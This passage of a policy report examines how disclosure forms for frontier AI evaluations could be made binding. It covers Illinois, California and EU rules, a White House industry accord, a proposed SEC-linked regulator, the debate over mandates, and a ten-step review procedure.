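The code is less exact about access for outsiders. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. A developer can therefore describe poor access accurately and leave the AI Office to decide whether it was enough.

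The laws in California, New York and Illinois share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's law is the strictest because only it requires annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The details below come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted Public Act 104-0538. Anyone who has to comply should check them against the enacted text.

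The bill's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. When such a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. The bill does not require developers to report the number of test items, a confidence interval, the elicitation effort or the safeguards active during the test, and it only encourages them to match the industry's best practices. A report could therefore comply even if it had every gap that Reed and colleagues found.

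The audit rules are more demanding. The auditor's report must describe the audit's methodology, the nature of the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a copy, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving the report. But the audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. An auditor could therefore truthfully sign a favourable report on a developer that ran the tests it promised, even if those tests were poor.

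The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee must not depend on the findings. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that runs a joint business with the developer could do the audit.

Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Voluntary assessments do not always meet this standard. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. It also warns that exit clauses let a developer withhold adverse findings, so the public learns only that a review took place.

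California's SB 813 regulates auditors instead of developers. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set rules by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. Once designated, they must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes to their funding. They can lose the designation for misrepresentation, poor records or conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to hire these organisations. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

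The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. They also list a Connecticut pilot with up to five approved verifiers, and a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. None of the four commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes publication. The accord also doesn't set a testing method or appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these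 steps into laws or regulations".

### The plan for a regulator under the SEC

In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The plan was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees the brokerage firms that fund it, under authority from the SEC.

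Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal that week. Under his plan, independent technical experts would review AI models, and the industry would pay for the staff and computing power. The proposed body would develop test protocols with government agencies and national laboratories. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal.

Such a body could write a standard disclosure form, inspect the records behind it and update it faster than a legislature. It would also depend on the industry for money, though not on any single developer. The reported plan left open what assessments the regulator would make, who would fund it and what role the SEC would play.

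The administration chose a lighter approach in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord, which creates no regulator, as an endorsement of corporate "self-policing". The idea could still return. On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

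### Four ways to make a form binding

| Route | Who checks the form | Cost of a false entry | Position of small evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary norm | Researchers and journalists, using published material | Damage to reputation | They can start with a short form, but may gain little from it |
| Buyer's or insurer's condition | The buyer or insurer, or an expert it hires | Damages, a cancelled contract or a refused claim | They may face a different questionnaire from every customer |
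| Securities rule | The SEC, and investors who sue | Penalties and lawsuits | They rarely file anything, but could face claims if a company relies on their results |
| Statute | An attorney general or regulator, sometimes with an auditor | A fine or the loss of a licence | They may struggle to afford the staff and security the law requires |

A voluntary norm is the quickest to introduce, but it can leave developers to decide when it applies. The practices that the Frontier Model Forum published in August 2025 cover third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found the commitments too vague for readers to tell whether the companies had kept them. Good practices can also develop under voluntary norms without spreading between companies.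 A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would score 54%, three times the median score.

A buyer can refuse to sign a contract until the seller completes the form, and an insurer can charge more when the entries are weak. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe how rising premiums led owners of commercial property to install new roofs and make other improvements. An AI insurer could offer a lower premium to a company whose supplier's evidence was "sufficient" under item 9. But the same paper reports that AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales, and a buyer with such a promise has less reason to read the form. Buyers and insurers also think mainly about their own losses, so they will want to know how often a model gives customers wrong answers, but may not pay much to find out whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

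*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI to two existing securities filings. Listed companies would report material AI incidents on Form 8-K within four business days and describe how they manage AI risks each year on Form 10-K. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The proposal follows the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity. Strauss and colleagues believe that rule has made incident reports faster and easier to compare, and that companies adapted easily because earlier guidance had prepared them.

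This route has two weaknesses for evaluation results. First, Strauss and colleagues want companies to report effects on their business instead of abstract capabilities, so a worrying score on a biology test might never appear in a filing. Second, OpenAI and Anthropic are private, so they do not have to file regular reports, although anti-fraud rules still apply to them. In July, according to Claims Journal, both were considering a stock market listing, which would require them to file.

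AI disclosures in company filings also have the same main failing as the credit rating form. More than half of the Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, but a study cited by Strauss and colleagues found that companies such as Netflix and Salesforce described the risks in superficial boilerplate. Strauss and colleagues reviewed 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings themselves and found almost only commercial and financial news.

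A statute can cover private companies and risks to people who never bought the product. Its effect depends on the penalty, and American penalties are small. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a repeat violation in Illinois is $3 million, or 0.03% of revenue, while the maximum EU fine would be $300 million. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for the penalty, so an investor or rival who spots a false entry can do no more than report it.

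Illinois also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer published the adapted form for a biological or cyber evaluation, its entries could fall under this ban even though no law required the form. That would make the entries more trustworthy, but a cautious lawyer might advise the company to publish fewer of them. A legislature could remove this incentive to publish less by making the most important items compulsory.

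Small evaluators need help whichever route a government chooses. SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports written for similar requirements elsewhere, so a two-person consultancy could complete one form for several customers and regulators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest publishing results in tiers, with the full record available to the company and an oversight body and only a short structured statement available to the public. A small evaluator would then not need its own legal team to negotiate what it may publish. The seven-item version of the adapted form would also reduce the work.

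The cybersecurity rule suggests that evaluators could first test the form voluntarily, government buyers could then require it in their contracts, and a statute could follow once experience had shown which entries people use. The statute should require evaluators to disclose their methods without prescribing which methods they use.

### The dispute over mandates

Supporters argue that outsiders need a reliable way to check developers' claims. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 model reports and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. Some of the third parties that did the rest received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. A compulsory form would show readers who produced each result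 and make results on the same test easier to compare.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in US and EU law approached. The laws may have prompted this, but the timing doesn't prove it. Any improvement was also partial, because some of the new frameworks lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

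Critics expect mandatory disclosure to become box-ticking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The record of the credit rating form supports this worry. Both cases are evidence against vague or narrow requirements more than against mandates in general, but legislators often produce such requirements when they have to compromise.

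A second objection is that rules could fix methods in place while the science is still immature. If a law had set the harness for ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026, it might have locked in the one that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but concede that much of the knowledge needed to design it does not yet exist. The objection is a good argument against prescribing tests, but a much weaker one against making evaluators disclose which test they chose, since readers need that information most when methods are still changing.

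Critics also fear that evaluators will choose tests for how the results will look when reported. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming findings about new capabilities already attract the most attention from the media and company founders, which puts pressure on evaluators to produce them. A form could add a different bias, because a multiple-choice test has a clear score, a confidence interval and a human comparison, while a month of expert probing may leave half the entries blank. If reviewers treat blanks as faults, evaluators will run more multiple-choice tests. The form should therefore accept "not applicable" with a reason, and reviewers should judge whether the test suits the claim before they count missing entries.

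The most basic objection is that evaluations change nothing unless someone has to act on them. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a forum post, claims that no external evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything. Events in 2026 weaken that claim. According to Claims Journal, US export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily in June, and OpenAI made significant changes to Sol before release at the government's request. Both companies called the measures excessive for the safety issues that officials had identified. But the government improvised these decisions, and no evaluation regime required them.

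The best evidence on this point is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings about advanced models, then narrowed these down:

- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.
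- 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk.
- For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Only 25 had one.
- Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would count as not having responded. The 86% therefore shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether companies acted on the findings, not that companies ignored them. That is itself a serious problem if evaluations are meant to hold companies accountable.

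Critics can point out that publishing 449 reports produced few visible responses, so better-documented reports might not produce more, though supporters can reply that nobody had to respond. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for access, response, remediation and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of food, medicines and transport. A mandate should therefore include a duty to respond. Within a fixed period, the developer would have to state next to each adverse finding what it had changed, or why it had changed nothing. This would also let researchers repeat the study to see whether the form had any effect.

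### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer may be a regulator, a buyer, a journalist or a colleague of the evaluator. The steps below suit the adapted form, and only the seventh requires special powers.

1. Write down the decision that depends on the result, and the claim the result would have to support. A score that is good enough for choosing a coding assistant may be far too weak for deciding that a model is safe to release.
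2. Check what the evaluator tested, with which harness, and who ran the test (items 1, 2 and 16). If the form compares scores, check that the conditions match. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra would have failed at this step.
3. Cross out every sentence that would be equally true of another result. Treat an entry with nothing left as blank.
4. Recalculate at least one figure. The score and the number of questions are enough for a rough confidence interval, and the counts should add up to the totals.
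5. Read the entries on access, information quality, payment, elicitation, safeguards and contamination (items 5, 9, 10 and 17 to 19). For each gap, ask whether it would make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.
6. Search for evidence from outside the form, such as a correction, an audit of the benchmark or another evaluator's score for the same version.
7. If you can demand records, choose one entry at random and trace it back to the logs. The evaluator should not know in advance which entry you will choose.
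8. Check who signed for each entry, and whether anyone refused.
9. Take the most doubtful assumption under item 13 and suppose that it is false. If the conclusion no longer holds, the result can't support the decision alone.
10. Accept the result for the claim in step 1, accept it for a narrower claim, return the form with questions, or reject it. Record the reason and the date, and look at the result again if the model, its safeguards or the benchmark changes.
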